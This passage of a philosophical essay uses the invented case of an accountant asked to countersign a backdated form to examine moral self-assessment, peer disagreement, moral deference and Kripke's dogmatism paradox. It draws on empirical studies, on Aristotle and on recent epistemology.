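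These results show a double standard, since the participants trusted their own good opinion of themselves but did not allow that most other people had an equally good claim to one. They don't show that 90 per cent of people are less moral than they think. The benchmark for the average person comes from what people said about themselves. If everyone exaggerates, the low ratings of the average person may be accurate and the mistake may lie in the self-ratings. Tappin and McKay also mention that underrating strangers may be prudent, because trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than distrusting an honest one.

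Even so, the findings count against Aristotle's claim that undue humility is more common than vanity, at least when people rate their own morals. He could reply that he meant people who hold back from noble actions, and that someone may rate herself highly and still hold back. The findings also apply to Ruth only indirectly, because she is comparing herself with a colleague she has known for years, and people may rate a familiar colleague more carefully than an imaginary average person.

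People who feel morally superior may not behave better than others. In Tappin and McKay's *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, 827 people played a game in which one player could send another up to 20 cents. The experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second chose how much to return. In a separate study of 825 people, half could share 30 cents with a partner who had no say. Feeling superior to the average person did not predict how much people trusted others with money, or how much they returned or shared.

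People's opinion of their own morality, without the comparison, was a slightly better predictor. It correlated at 0.12 with trusting, 0.15 with returning money and 0.06 with sharing, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Anonymous games with small sums are a limited test of character, and *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* mentions other experiments in which people behaved better after being made to feel superior. But the correlations fit the invented example, in which feeling sure of one's virtue is weak evidence of it.

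### How steady people's moral judgements are

Ruth might flatter herself about her character and still judge particular cases well. We can test people's judgement without deciding who is right by checking whether it changes with something irrelevant, such as the order in which they hear about two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, ran this test on professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

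In one pair of cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the pushing case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Among philosophers who read the pushing case first, 73 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54 per cent of those who read the switch case first. The other two groups showed shifts of about the same size.

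The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read the switch case first, and 46 per cent if they had read the pushing case first. When the experimenters also arranged a second pair of cases to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. He suggests that some philosophers had picked a principle to justify judgements they had already made.

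Perhaps these philosophers had answered too quickly, or had never formed a settled opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested both possibilities in 2015 with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers as much as it did the others'. Across all participants, 24 per cent rated pushing the man and flipping the switch equally when the switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when it came second.

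Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about these cases and the doctrine before the experiment. The order of the cases affected them no less than it affected everyone else. This is the most troubling result for Ruth, because it suggests that people cannot easily tell whether their own moral opinions are stable. If she tells Daniel that she has always thought this way about records, she may be wrong about that too.

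The evidence has limits. The 2015 study did not replicate the finding about principles, as 59 per cent of philosophers accepted double effect after seeing the switch case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. A shift from 24 to 45 per cent could also come from about a fifth of the respondents, with everyone else's opinion unchanged. Few people ever have to decide what to do about a runaway boxcar, so the results may not apply to Ruth, who has handled hundreds of forms.

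Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later, large online study that tested laypeople and expert moral philosophers on five other biases. One case involved a shark swimming towards five people, and the question mentioned either how many would be saved or how many would be killed. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, the philosophers who ran the study, found that some of the biases affected the experts too, although the experts did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

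An Aristotelian may fairly reply that these results are unsurprising, because a doctorate in ethics does not make anyone practically wise. But nobody has run the same experiments on people chosen for their virtue, so Aristotelians have no evidence that such people would do better.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Ruth may still know that it would be wrong to sign. Many philosophers think that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. In Colin Radford's example, a man who insists that he knows no English history gives the right date for the death of Elizabeth I but thinks he is guessing. He had learned the date years before and forgotten that he had. McDowell's kind person is similar in that she has to see that visiting a sick neighbour is the thing to do, but needs no opinion about whether she is kind.

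Ruth doesn't need to prove her own virtue before she can know anything about the form. The base-rate example shows that she has little reason to call herself virtuous, but she may still be able to see what honesty requires.

This reply helps less once she wonders whether she is a good judge. Even if someone in Christensen's drug trial took the placebo and did the algebra perfectly, he should be less sure of his answer while he thinks he may have taken the drug. Similarly, if Ruth learns that people who feel as she does are often mistaken, she has a reason for doubt even if she is not mistaken herself. Daniel can also say that he knows without knowing that he knows.

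Allan Hazlett proposed another response to such doubts in a 2012 article. He argued that it can be reasonable to believe something while suspending judgement about whether that belief is reasonable. Ruth would go on believing that the false date is wrong, but if Daniel asked her whether she was being reasonable, she would say that she did not know. On Hazlett's view, humility means being careful with opinions about how well founded one's own beliefs are.

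The proposal has some appeal because the two questions call for different evidence. The date on the form bears on whether signing would be wrong, and Daniel's dissent bears on how well Ruth has thought about it. But Ruth would have to say, "It would be wrong to sign, but I can't tell whether I have good reason to think so", which sounds awkward. Hazlett can answer that this is much less odd than saying "It would be wrong to sign, and I have no good reason to think so", since doubting whether a belief is reasonable is different from judging it unreasonable.

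A harder problem is that Ruth's doubt is about whether she has weighed the facts correctly, and those facts are all she has to support her belief. If she takes the doubt seriously, it is hard to see why she should remain just as sure. She would also be letting Martin lose his job over a belief she could not call reasonable. Hazlett's position therefore suits her better on the night of the argument, when she can keep her opinion and go on thinking, than on Thursday, when she has to act on it.

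### Whether to underrate oneself

If most people think too well of their own morals, Ruth might try to err in the other direction. Pritchard (2018), in *Intellectual humility and the epistemology of disagreement*, cites Julia Driver's 1989 work as the leading example of the view that humble people underrate their own abilities. Driver, writing about modesty, argued that a modest person underestimates herself to a limited extent. She considered this a virtue, even though it depends on ignorance, because it eases the jealousy people feel when they rank themselves against one another. Pritchard thinks this view comes closest to the everyday idea of humility, since we expect a humble person to believe she is less accomplished than she is, rather than pretend to believe it.

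Aristotle would call this undue humility, and it can do harm in a disagreement. Suppose Ruth is right about such cases 90 per cent of the time but thinks she is right only 80 per cent. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with her. By the formula for weighing a dissent, and on the same assumptions, she should be about 69 per cent confident that she is right. Because she underrates herself, she treats him as an equal, and her confidence falls to 50 per cent. If she then signs, Driver's kind of modesty has led her to falsify a record.

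Driver's critics deny that modest people must be mistaken about themselves. Owen Flanagan argued that modesty only requires not overestimating oneself, so a person who knows exactly how good she is can be modest. Pritchard mentions Jason Brennan's related proposal that a modest person holds herself to higher standards than she would apply to others. Pritchard himself prefers to explain humility by respect for other people. On that view, Ruth's humility has more to do with how she listens than with how she rates herself.

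Brennan's version is the most useful to Ruth. She could hold her own reasoning to a higher standard than Daniel's before letting Martin lose his job over it, without believing anything false about herself. Driver's version could not guide her, because nobody can decide to underestimate herself. If Ruth knows that she is right 90 per cent of the time and says 80, she is only pretending. But if she believes the figure is 90 and then reads about Tappin and McKay's participants, she may reasonably correct her estimate to 80, which might still be too high.

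### Checks that do not assume the disputed belief

To correct her estimate by the right amount, Ruth needs evidence about herself that Daniel could accept whatever he thought about the form. She can start with her past mistakes, relying on old emails and files rather than memory. She should count only cases where she later changed her mind, or where she and Daniel agree that she was wrong. The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose she finds 12 mistakes, and in 10 she had been too strict. If her mistakes leaned neither way, 10 or more out of 12 would be too strict only about 2 per cent of the time. This record would therefore give her good reason to suspect that she is being too strict with Martin.

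Even this record could mislead Ruth. People complain about strict treatment but rarely about leniency, so she may have heard about more of her harsh decisions than her lenient ones. The record also omits any mistake she still doesn't recognise. So although a long list of admitted errors can show that she judges badly, she can't conclude from a short one that she judges well.

Self-interest is easier to examine. If the auditors caught a false date, Ruth could lose her own job for countersigning it, so refusing is safer for her. Her reluctance to sign may therefore come partly from fear, though refusing may still be right, since people's interests often coincide with their duties. She can test for fear by imagining that an accountant at another firm has asked for her advice about the same form. This helps because Tobia and colleagues (2013) found that even professional philosophers judged moral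 cases differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or someone else acting. If Ruth would tell the other accountant to sign, she should distrust her own refusal. If she would advise refusing, she has less reason to blame fear, though she may sympathise with the accountant because they face the same risk.

Tiredness and anger are different because they pass. Ruth argued with Daniel for a whole evening after a day at work, and he called her cruel. She can think about the form again after a night's sleep, starting with Martin's children instead of the date. If her answer changes, she has learned that it depended on her mood or on where she began. If it stays the same, she can rule out her mood but not a lasting bias. She should not expect too much from reflection alone, since it did little for the participants in the 2015 experiment.

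Ruth's most informative check is probably to ask other people, provided she chooses them well. If she picks them after the quarrel, she will be tempted to pick people who agree with her, so she should ask people whose judgement she trusted before it, preferably including someone Daniel trusted too. She and Daniel could write a description of the case together, leave out who holds which view, and send it to each person separately. If three people they both trusted say that signing would be wrong, Ruth has evidence that does not depend on her own reasoning about the form. Their agreement is weaker evidence if all three trained in the same audit department.

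Passing several weak checks can give much stronger evidence of virtue than passing one. In the earlier example, the person who feels sure of her virtue has a 12.5 per cent chance of having it. If 80 per cent of people with the virtue would pass a certain check, and 30 per cent of people without it would, passing raises her chance to about 28 per cent. Passing a second, equally reliable check raises it to about 50 per cent, and a third to about 73 per cent. Failing the first would have reduced it to about 4 per cent. These figures assume that a person without the virtue who passes one check is no more likely to pass the next. That assumption is optimistic, because someone who is good at deceiving herself about her motives will probably also deceive herself about her record.

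Daniel can run the same checks on himself. He may discover that he is fonder of Martin than he had realised, or that he has excused his friends before in ways he now regrets. Ruth would then have a reason to trust him less, independent of her opinion of the form. But if he does as well as she does, she would have to treat him as her equal in judging these things.

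## When the other person judges just as well

Suppose Ruth takes the case to Helen, a senior colleague. The two admire each other equally. Helen once lost an important client because she would not alter a figure, and junior staff go to her when they are in trouble. She reads the file, thinks about it overnight and says that Ruth should backdate the form. Ruth cannot attribute this advice to greed, callousness or indifference to paperwork.

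If two virtuous people disagree, then on McDowell's account of virtue one of them must have fallen short this time, unless the case has no right answer. So "virtuous" must mean something more ordinary here, a settled good character that makes someone an excellent but fallible judge.

In *Intellectual Humility, Knowledge-How, and Disagreement*, Carter and Pritchard describe it as a familiar point that an intellectually virtuous person should respond with humility when a recognised peer disagrees. Virtue therefore seems to require Ruth to give way, but Helen has the same reason to be humble about her own opinion.

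### The manager and the pitcher

The philosopher Christopher Gowans argues in *Moral Virtue and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Philosophical Topics, 2010) that virtuous people who are epistemic peers may sometimes disagree about what to do without either having to change their judgement. He bases this partly on a comparison with other practical decisions, such as a baseball manager's decision to change pitchers. He argues that in both cases the role and responsibilities of the person deciding, and the complexity of the decision, favour a steadfast view.

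A baseball manager deciding whether to replace a tiring pitcher has to weigh how tired the pitcher is, how good the next batters are, who is ready to replace him and whom the team will need tomorrow. Suppose the manager wants to leave the pitcher in, and a coach who knows just as much would take him out. Few people would call the manager irrational for leaving him in.

The manager's role partly explains why. The club has given him the decision, he must make it before the next batter, and he will have to answer for it. Ruth is in a similar position because the form needs her signature. Firms require a second signature to get a second person's independent judgement, so the rule would be pointless if Ruth signed whenever a respected colleague told her to.

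But a role gives someone the authority to decide without making them more likely to be right. The manager could tell the coach, "It's a toss-up, and I'm leaving him in." If they bet on whether the pitcher would get the next batter out, the manager's job would give him no reason to offer better odds. And if the firm made Helen the countersigner, the decision would become hers, but neither woman's opinion would be any more or less likely to be true.

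Complexity looks like a better reason for the manager to keep his belief. He may have watched this pitcher all season and sense that the pitcher has more left, without being able to say what he has noticed. He then has evidence the coach lacks and can keep more of his confidence. But the coach may also have noticed things he can't put into words. Good judges are also most often wrong about complicated questions, which gives both men a reason to be less sure.

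Gowans could reply that his thesis is about judgements of what to do. In Book 6, chapter 10, Aristotle says that practical wisdom gives commands, whereas understanding only judges, although both deal with the same matters (1143a8–10). Helen can judge the case, but Ruth has to decide what she will do. If keeping her judgement means sticking to her conclusion about what to do, the comparison with the manager supports Ruth well. But it gives her much less reason to stay 90 per cent sure that Helen is mistaken.

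The two kinds of judgement can also call for different kinds of expert. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) compare accounts of moral experts as authorities on what to believe with accounts of them as people skilled in acting, and find no convincing reason to reduce moral expertise to either. The manager's skill in deciding under pressure doesn't by itself make him a better authority than the coach on what will happen next.

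Ruth must also consider how sure she is. Nguyen (2010) points out in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement* that most people think a drastic and irrevocable act, such as killing someone, requires being very sure that it is right. If Ruth is wrong, Martin may lose his job, which is more serious than the game a manager may lose by guessing wrong. Ruth also has until Thursday to consult someone else, while the manager has no time to do so.

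Gowans does not deny that there is a truth about the questions on which virtuous people disagree. He suggests that his considerations are rather different from those in traditional arguments that moral disagreement counts against objective moral truth. The baseball case fits this, since one pitcher might in fact have done better than the other even though the manager and the coach both judged reasonably.

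### Whether there has to be one right answer

Perhaps Ruth and Helen disagree because the question has no exact answer. Aristotle warns in Book 1, chapter 3 that ethics allows only limited precision. What is noble or just varies so much that people think it depends on convention alone, and even good things such as wealth and courage have ruined some people. He concludes that we should accept conclusions that hold for the most part. An educated person expects only as much precision as the subject allows, and does not demand proofs from an orator or accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician (1094b11–27).

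This excuses Ruth from proving to Helen that she is right. But it also gives Ruth a reason not to be certain, since a rule that holds for the most part may fail in Martin's case. Aristotle says that theft, adultery and murder are always wrong (1107a8–17), so he does not think every moral question is imprecise. Ruth may think falsifying a record is always wrong too, while Helen, who would never falsify one for gain, thinks it is not.

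In *Normative Virtue Ethics* (1996), Rosalind Hursthouse argues that virtue ethics can resolve the dilemmas that have a resolution without assuming in advance that every dilemma has one. In her later book *On Virtue Ethics*, she allows that two virtuous people facing the same irresolvable dilemma may act differently and both act well.

Suppose Ruth has decided to refuse and wonders when to tell Martin, whose mother is having an operation tonight. Helen would tell him now so he can prepare, and Ruth would wait until morning. Both choices could be honest and kind, and neither woman has to think the other would be acting wrongly.

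The dispute about the form is different because each woman thinks the other's choice would be wrong. If it were one of Hursthouse's irresolvable dilemmas, both would be mistaken. Ruth could still refuse to sign, but she would have to give up her belief that signing would be wrong.

Some of their disagreement may also be about whether an act was right rather than whether it was the right decision. Van Zyl, in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?*, discusses a case from Michael Walzer in which a politician orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. Hursthouse thinks that in a tragic dilemma a virtuous person can make the right decision and yet do something too terrible to count as right, which mars her life even though she is not to blame. Van Zyl replies that if a blameless person does what a virtuous person would do in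 those circumstances, she acts well, however much sorrow it causes her.

Two people could therefore agree on the decision and still describe the act differently. When Helen says that refusing would be terrible, Ruth should ask whether Helen means that it would be the wrong decision or only that a decent person would hate doing it. Ruth can accept the second without changing her mind. *Fallacies and moral dilemmas* argues that people who debate dilemmas often overlook the possibility of resolving one "with remainder", such as regret. If Ruth lies awake thinking about Martin's children, that does not show that she decided wrongly.

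Philosophers also disagree about whether one body of evidence can support more than one verdict. According to the Uniqueness Thesis, it supports only one attitude to any given claim, so Ruth or Helen must have misjudged the evidence. Permissivists hold that careful people can sometimes reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If permissivists are right, Ruth and Helen might both have reasoned well, and Helen's dissent need not be a sign that Ruth reasoned badly.

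*Persistent disagreement* gives two examples that seem to call for different treatment. When Fred and George, who spell equally well, disagree about how to spell "ignominious", they should probably suspend judgement and look in a dictionary. Jack and Jill, both palaeontologists, disagree about what happened to the Neanderthals, and they have nothing like a dictionary to consult. Some of their evidence is misleading, and experts disagree about which. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* defends the philosopher Catherine Elgin's argument that in some disagreements between peers, neither side has to revise its position.

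One reason to let Jack and Jill keep their positions is that a field benefits when researchers pursue rival theories. A firm could benefit in the same way if Ruth argued for strict rules and Helen for lenient ones over several years. This gives each of them a reason to keep developing her case, but she could do that without being sure of it, so it doesn't help Ruth decide by Thursday what to believe about the form.

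Even if both women reasoned well, as permissivism allows, they cannot both be right. If careful people who consider cases like this one split about evenly, they are right only about half the time. Once Ruth knows this, she can still deny that she was careless, but she has little reason to be confident in her conclusion. Permissivism is more plausible for small differences, for example if Ruth were 80 per cent sure and Helen 70 per cent sure of the same thing.

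*Intellectual Virtues and Reasonable Disagreement* treats the truth of the Uniqueness Thesis as secondary. It argues that people who disagree need an intellectual kind of practical wisdom to balance fortitude against humility and open-mindedness. Ruth needs that balance, but if Helen has it too and they still disagree, having it doesn't settle how sure either of them should be.

### Seeing the reasons for oneself

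There may be something wrong with adopting Helen's opinion even if she is just as likely to be right. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Many people who are comfortable relying on a map app feel uneasy about relying on the moral one, even if its answers are true. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means holding a moral belief because somebody else holds it.

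Alison Hills attributes the unease to the value of moral understanding. Fritz sets out her account in detail in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must believe that it is wrong, know the reason and grasp how the reason makes it wrong. She must also be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, work out from the reason that the act is wrong, and do the same in similar cases. If Ruth signed only because Helen told her to, she would not know what to do next month when a different form came in late.

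Hills thinks that virtue requires this kind of understanding, because a virtuous person responds to the reasons that make an act right. Another person's word is a "rival basis" for belief, and Ruth cannot respond to those reasons just by relying on it. Hills allows exceptions, for instance when someone has good reason to think that they cannot gain the understanding themselves. In other cases, an Aristotelian can say that Helen's opinion is no substitute for Ruth's own judgement.

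Hills then extends the argument to disagreement. Suppose Helen tells Ruth that the auditors have never used these dates for anything. That fact could help explain why signing would be acceptable, so Ruth should take it into account. But Helen's *belief* that signing would be acceptable could not explain why it would be, even if her belief were good evidence. Hills concludes that Ruth should not change her moral belief just because Helen disagrees.

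Fritz objects that this does not follow. When Ruth learns Helen's opinion, she could become less sure, suspend judgement, or rely on Helen's judgement and adopt her view. Only the last is moral deference, so an argument against deference does not show that the other two are wrong.

Fritz supports this with two imaginary people, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also follows a rule that he calls Minimal Humility. If she learns that the vast majority of people who have considered a question for longer than she has disagree with her, she becomes slightly less confident, as long as she can still keep her belief. This humility doesn't reduce her understanding. She can explain her beliefs and apply them to new cases just as well as Ephraim can, and she can act for the same reasons.

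Suspending judgement is different, because Ruth cannot understand why signing is wrong unless she believes that it is. Fritz replies that people often have to suspend judgement while they think through a hard question, and nobody considers this a failure to seek understanding. Moral inquiry also has to avoid merely apparent understanding. Ruth might explain clearly why the date matters, apply her explanation consistently to a hundred other forms, and still be wrong. She can take Helen's disagreement as a warning of that possibility.

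Howell instead explains what is wrong with deference in terms of virtue. A virtuous person's beliefs fit with her feelings, motives and other beliefs, and a belief taken from someone else may not. If Ruth adopted Helen's view without seeing its point, she might sign the form while still feeling that signing was shameful. Fritz answers that becoming less sure only weakens a belief Ruth already has, and does not add an isolated new one. It would also be odd for her to look for an argument of her own that made her exactly 20 per cent less sure, so when she lowers her confidence because of Helen, she is not usually neglecting a better way to do it.

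Fritz's objection succeeds against the claim that understanding requires steadfastness, but Hills may still be right that Ruth should not *base* a moral belief on Helen's word. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* disputes Hills's account on other grounds. It argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If experience matters, Helen may have learned something from watching a colleague lose his job that she can't fully explain to Ruth. Ruth would then have a reason to take Helen's verdict seriously even if Helen's arguments seem weak.

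### Other people as a check

Nguyen argues that disagreement can affect a person's confidence even though she still judges for herself. He opposes what he calls moral self-sufficiency, the view that we may use other people's arguments and information but should give their disagreement itself no weight.

Nguyen compares this to mathematics homework that students have to do themselves. Copying a classmate's answer breaks the rule, but comparing answers does not, and a student who finds a difference has reason to doubt both. Similarly, Ruth can do all her own thinking about the form and then, without obeying Helen, use Helen's opinion to check how well she has reasoned. Nguyen believes this makes her more autonomous, because she is taking more responsibility for getting the answer right.

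Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, also rejects the common view that people may ignore a disagreement once it has made them think again. If Ruth's sense of what honesty requires is slightly too strict, it will still be too strict when she reconsiders the form on Wednesday, so her second verdict cannot fully remove the doubt that Helen raised about the first.

Nguyen also turns the argument from understanding around. The philosopher Philip Nickel holds that we have a duty to seek moral understanding, and Nguyen takes him to base this duty on the need to act rightly. People who understand their reasons can adjust when circumstances change, but people who merely follow advice cannot. Faulty judgement also leads to wrong acts, however. Nguyen concludes that if acting rightly requires us to seek understanding, it also requires us to check our judgement, and perhaps even to look for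 people who disagree.

One weakness in his argument is the claim that this kind of checking uses only non-moral information. Helen's disagreement is a fact about her psychology, but Ruth can treat it as a sign of error only if she also thinks Helen judges honesty and kindness well, and that is partly a moral opinion. This weakness matters a great deal when people dispute each other's character, but it does not help Ruth here, because she already thinks Helen is a good judge.

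Aristotle had less to say about disagreement, but he expected people to consult one another. In Book 3, chapter 3, he says that we bring in others to help us deliberate about important matters because we do not trust ourselves to work them out (1112b10–11). He is discussing questions whose outcome is unclear, and he says that we deliberate more about navigation than about physical training because people have worked out navigation less exactly. Most of the chapter is about how to achieve a goal, so he may have been thinking more of practical advice than of verdicts about right and wrong. Still, it would be strange for Ruth to consult Helen because she distrusted her own judgement and then give Helen's answer no weight merely because it differed from hers.

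### If Helen sides with Daniel

Helen's dissent should affect Ruth more than Daniel's did, because it is harder to explain away and is the second Ruth has met. On the earlier figures, with Ruth right 90 per cent of the time and Daniel 60 per cent, his dissent leaves the odds at 6 to 1 in her favour. If Helen is as good a judge as Ruth and has judged independently, her dissent reduces the odds to 2 to 3, so Ruth should be only 40 per cent confident. If Daniel were also as good a judge as the two women, she should be only 10 per cent confident.

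If the case is so hard that each of them is right about such questions only 60 per cent of the time, Ruth should start out 60 per cent confident, and the two dissents should lower her confidence to 40 per cent. She should also ask how Helen heard about the case. If Helen first heard about it from Daniel, who described it as a question of cruelty, their opinions are not independent, and Ruth should lower her confidence by less.

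These figures raise a difficulty for both Fritz and Nguyen. If Ruth becomes only 10 per cent confident that signing would be wrong, she is 90 per cent confident that it would not be. She has reached that view through other people's opinions, which looks much like deference. Fritz suggests that we could avoid this by distinguishing high confidence from outright belief and setting a stricter standard for outright belief about moral matters. Ruth could then think Helen is probably right without believing it outright. But Martin will care about what she does, and she can hardly let him lose his job just because she has not yet understood an argument she thinks is probably sound.

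Ruth may still have reason to refuse after she has lost her belief that signing would be wrong. Suppose that exactly one of the two choices is wrong, and that signing wrongly would be *k* times as bad as refusing wrongly. If *p* is her confidence that signing would be wrong, she should refuse when:

*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*

At 40 per cent confidence, she should refuse if signing wrongly would be more than 1.5 times as bad as refusing wrongly. At 10 per cent, it would have to be more than nine times as bad. Ruth and Helen will probably disagree about *k* too, since they disagree about how much a false record matters. But the formula shows why refusing might be reasonable after one respected colleague has objected and very hard to justify after several have.

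Ruth should therefore go back to Helen before Thursday and ask for her reasons, including what she thinks Ruth has overlooked. She should also ask whether Helen would put her own name to the false date. If Helen hesitates, her advice may have been less considered than it seemed. Helen should be willing to reconsider too, because their disagreement gives them both equal reason for doubt.

If Ruth cannot see the point of Helen's reasons, she could still do as Helen says without sharing her belief. Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief, and gives the example of wearing the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about it. Countersigning is different, because Ruth would be telling the auditors that she vouches for the date herself.

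The two women may also find something they can both accept. They could give the true date with an explanatory note and together ask the partners to keep Martin on. Helen might still prefer the false date but consider this the next best choice, and the partners may listen to her when they would not listen to Ruth. If the partners refuse and Ruth still will not sign, she should tell Martin that two people whose judgement she respects think she is wrong.

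## Listening to objections when one takes the matter as settled

Suppose Ruth's checks have supported her view. Helen has looked at the file again and now agrees with her, as do two people whose judgement Daniel trusts. Ruth regards the matter as settled. On Wednesday Daniel asks for another hour of her time because he has thought of a new argument. If Ruth already knows that signing would be wrong, it isn't obvious what she could gain by listening, and a well-known puzzle seems to show that she should refuse.

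### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in a lecture in 1972 but did not publish it until 2011, so most philosophers first met it in the work of Gilbert Harman. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes Kripke's own steps. Applied to Ruth, they run roughly as follows:

1. Ruth knows that backdating the form would be wrong.
2. If it would be wrong, any evidence that it would be acceptable is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
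3. Ruth can see that this follows, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. If misleading evidence influenced her, she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, which is what she most wants to avoid.
5. Someone who knows that an action will lead to what she most wants to avoid should resolve now not to do it.
6. So Ruth should resolve now not to let any evidence against her belief influence her.

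The fifth step is hard to deny in ordinary cases. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, quotes Kripke's example of a man who knows that someone will shoot him if he opens the door and reasonably resolves to keep it shut. Yet the conclusion describes a dogmatist. A sceptic could even argue in reverse that, since nobody may ignore all contrary evidence, nobody knows anything.

Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, rejects both conclusions. He imagines being a library detective who sees Tom, whom he knows well, hide a book under his coat and walk out. The detective knows that Tom stole the book, so he also knows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. He then learns that Tom's mother has testified that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. She is lying, but the detective cannot tell. He is no longer justified in believing that he saw Tom, so he no longer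 knows that her evidence is misleading and cannot simply disregard it. Similarly, Ruth may know on Tuesday that any case for signing must be mistaken, then lose that knowledge because of something she hears on Wednesday.

This reply also applies to a person of firm character. Aristotle says in Book 6, chapter 5 that people cannot forget practical wisdom as they can forget other things they have learned (1140b28–30), but they can keep this ability to judge without keeping every verdict they reach with it. Similarly, the detective no longer knows who took the book after hearing the mother's testimony, even though his eyesight is as good as before.

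A more serious difficulty is that Harman's detective learns a new fact, whereas Daniel usually brings an argument about facts Ruth already knows. Still, an argument can plausibly take away her knowledge if she can find nothing wrong with it and her only reason to distrust it is that she dislikes the conclusion. On the right-reasons view, however, her knowledge could survive a clever but bad argument, and Harman's reply would then not explain why she should take the argument seriously.

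Ruth cannot always protect her knowledge by refusing to look, either. In another of Harman's examples, you saw your friend Donald off to Italy for the summer, and he is still there. But he has arranged for you to get letters from San Francisco saying that he has moved there, and two of them are in the unopened post on your table. Harman thinks that these letters keep you from knowing Donald is in Italy, even before you open them.

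Harman admits that he cannot state the rule that separates these cases, and not everyone will share his verdict. But he usefully suggests that unseen evidence matters because, when we draw a conclusion, we also implicitly conclude that no undiscovered evidence would undermine it, which is why a good scientist looks for evidence she may have overlooked. If Ruth deletes Daniel's messages unread, she has little right to assume that they contain nothing important.

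### Resolving in advance not to listen

Kripke thought Harman had missed part of the problem, because the puzzle is about a resolution made in advance. Harman explains why Ruth should not ignore Daniel's argument once she has heard it, but on Tuesday she has not yet heard it and still knows that signing would be wrong. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, asks why someone in her position shouldn't take a pill that would stop her from changing her mind, or avoid everyone who disagrees with her.

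Beddor answers part of this with a puzzle about a toxin. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day. You would drink it the next afternoon, but he will pay in the morning, so by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this in advance, you cannot rationally intend to drink it. Similarly, Ruth knows it would be irrational to ignore a strong argument once she had heard it, so she cannot rationally intend to ignore it. But as Beddor acknowledges, this does not yet explain what is wrong with avoiding the argument altogether.

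The simplest explanation is that Ruth might be mistaken. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that signing would be wrong. Daniel has an 80 per cent chance of convincing her that it is acceptable if it is, and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. Her risk of ending up with a false belief is 10 per cent if she refuses to listen and 6.5 per cent if she listens, made up of a 4.5 per cent chance that he will mislead her and a 2 per cent chance that she will wrongly resist him.

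The benefit depends on how well Ruth listens. If Daniel would convince her in 15 per cent of the cases where he was wrong, listening would raise her risk to 15.5 per cent, unless she allowed for his persuasiveness. Salow notes that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic if one doesn't expect to respond to it rationally. Ruth may therefore refuse to discuss the form at midnight with Martin crying in the next room, if she knows that by then she would agree to anything. But she should offer Daniel an hour the following morning.

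Salow thinks we can also solve the puzzle without probabilities. If you have read in *The Times* that Arsenal won last night, you will expect *The Guardian* to report the same result, so you have no reason to avoid reading it. Someone who did avoid it would have to think it might report a different result, and it is hard to see why he would then be so sure that Arsenal won. Salow compares the dogmatist to a schoolyard bully, who behaves badly because he is not self-assured enough.

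This does not cover every case, because we sometimes believe things while recognising that we might find evidence against them. Suppose you pick up a suitcase and judge that it weighs about 15 kg, and in any case less than 18. You think it might weigh more than 17.5 kg, and if you found out that it did, you would no longer be sure that it weighed less than 18, so finding out might seem to put a true belief at risk. Salow replies that finding out would make a difference only if the suitcase weighed more than 17.5 kg, and on that supposition you are not sure that your belief is true. Similarly, if an hour with Daniel would change Ruth's mind, he has probably noticed something important, and supposing that he has, she has no good reason to protect her belief.

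*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts Kripke's conclusion. It argues that someone who knows something, and wants above all to keep her true beliefs, may rationally ignore evidence against it. The paper makes this easier to accept by distinguishing two senses of "should". If Bernadette is gravely ill and the cup in front of her happens to contain a cure, then in one sense she should drink it, even though she has no idea that it would help. Similarly, it might be true that Ruth should ignore Daniel even if she cannot tell that she should.

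The paper adds that if Ruth knew that she knew, she could also know that she should ignore him. But Daniel, who is wrong, may be just as convinced that he knows. If both followed the advice to ignore evidence against what they know, neither would listen, and Daniel would never discover his mistake. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) takes the safer position that knowledge never entitles anyone to ignore contrary evidence.

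### Aristotle on stubborn people

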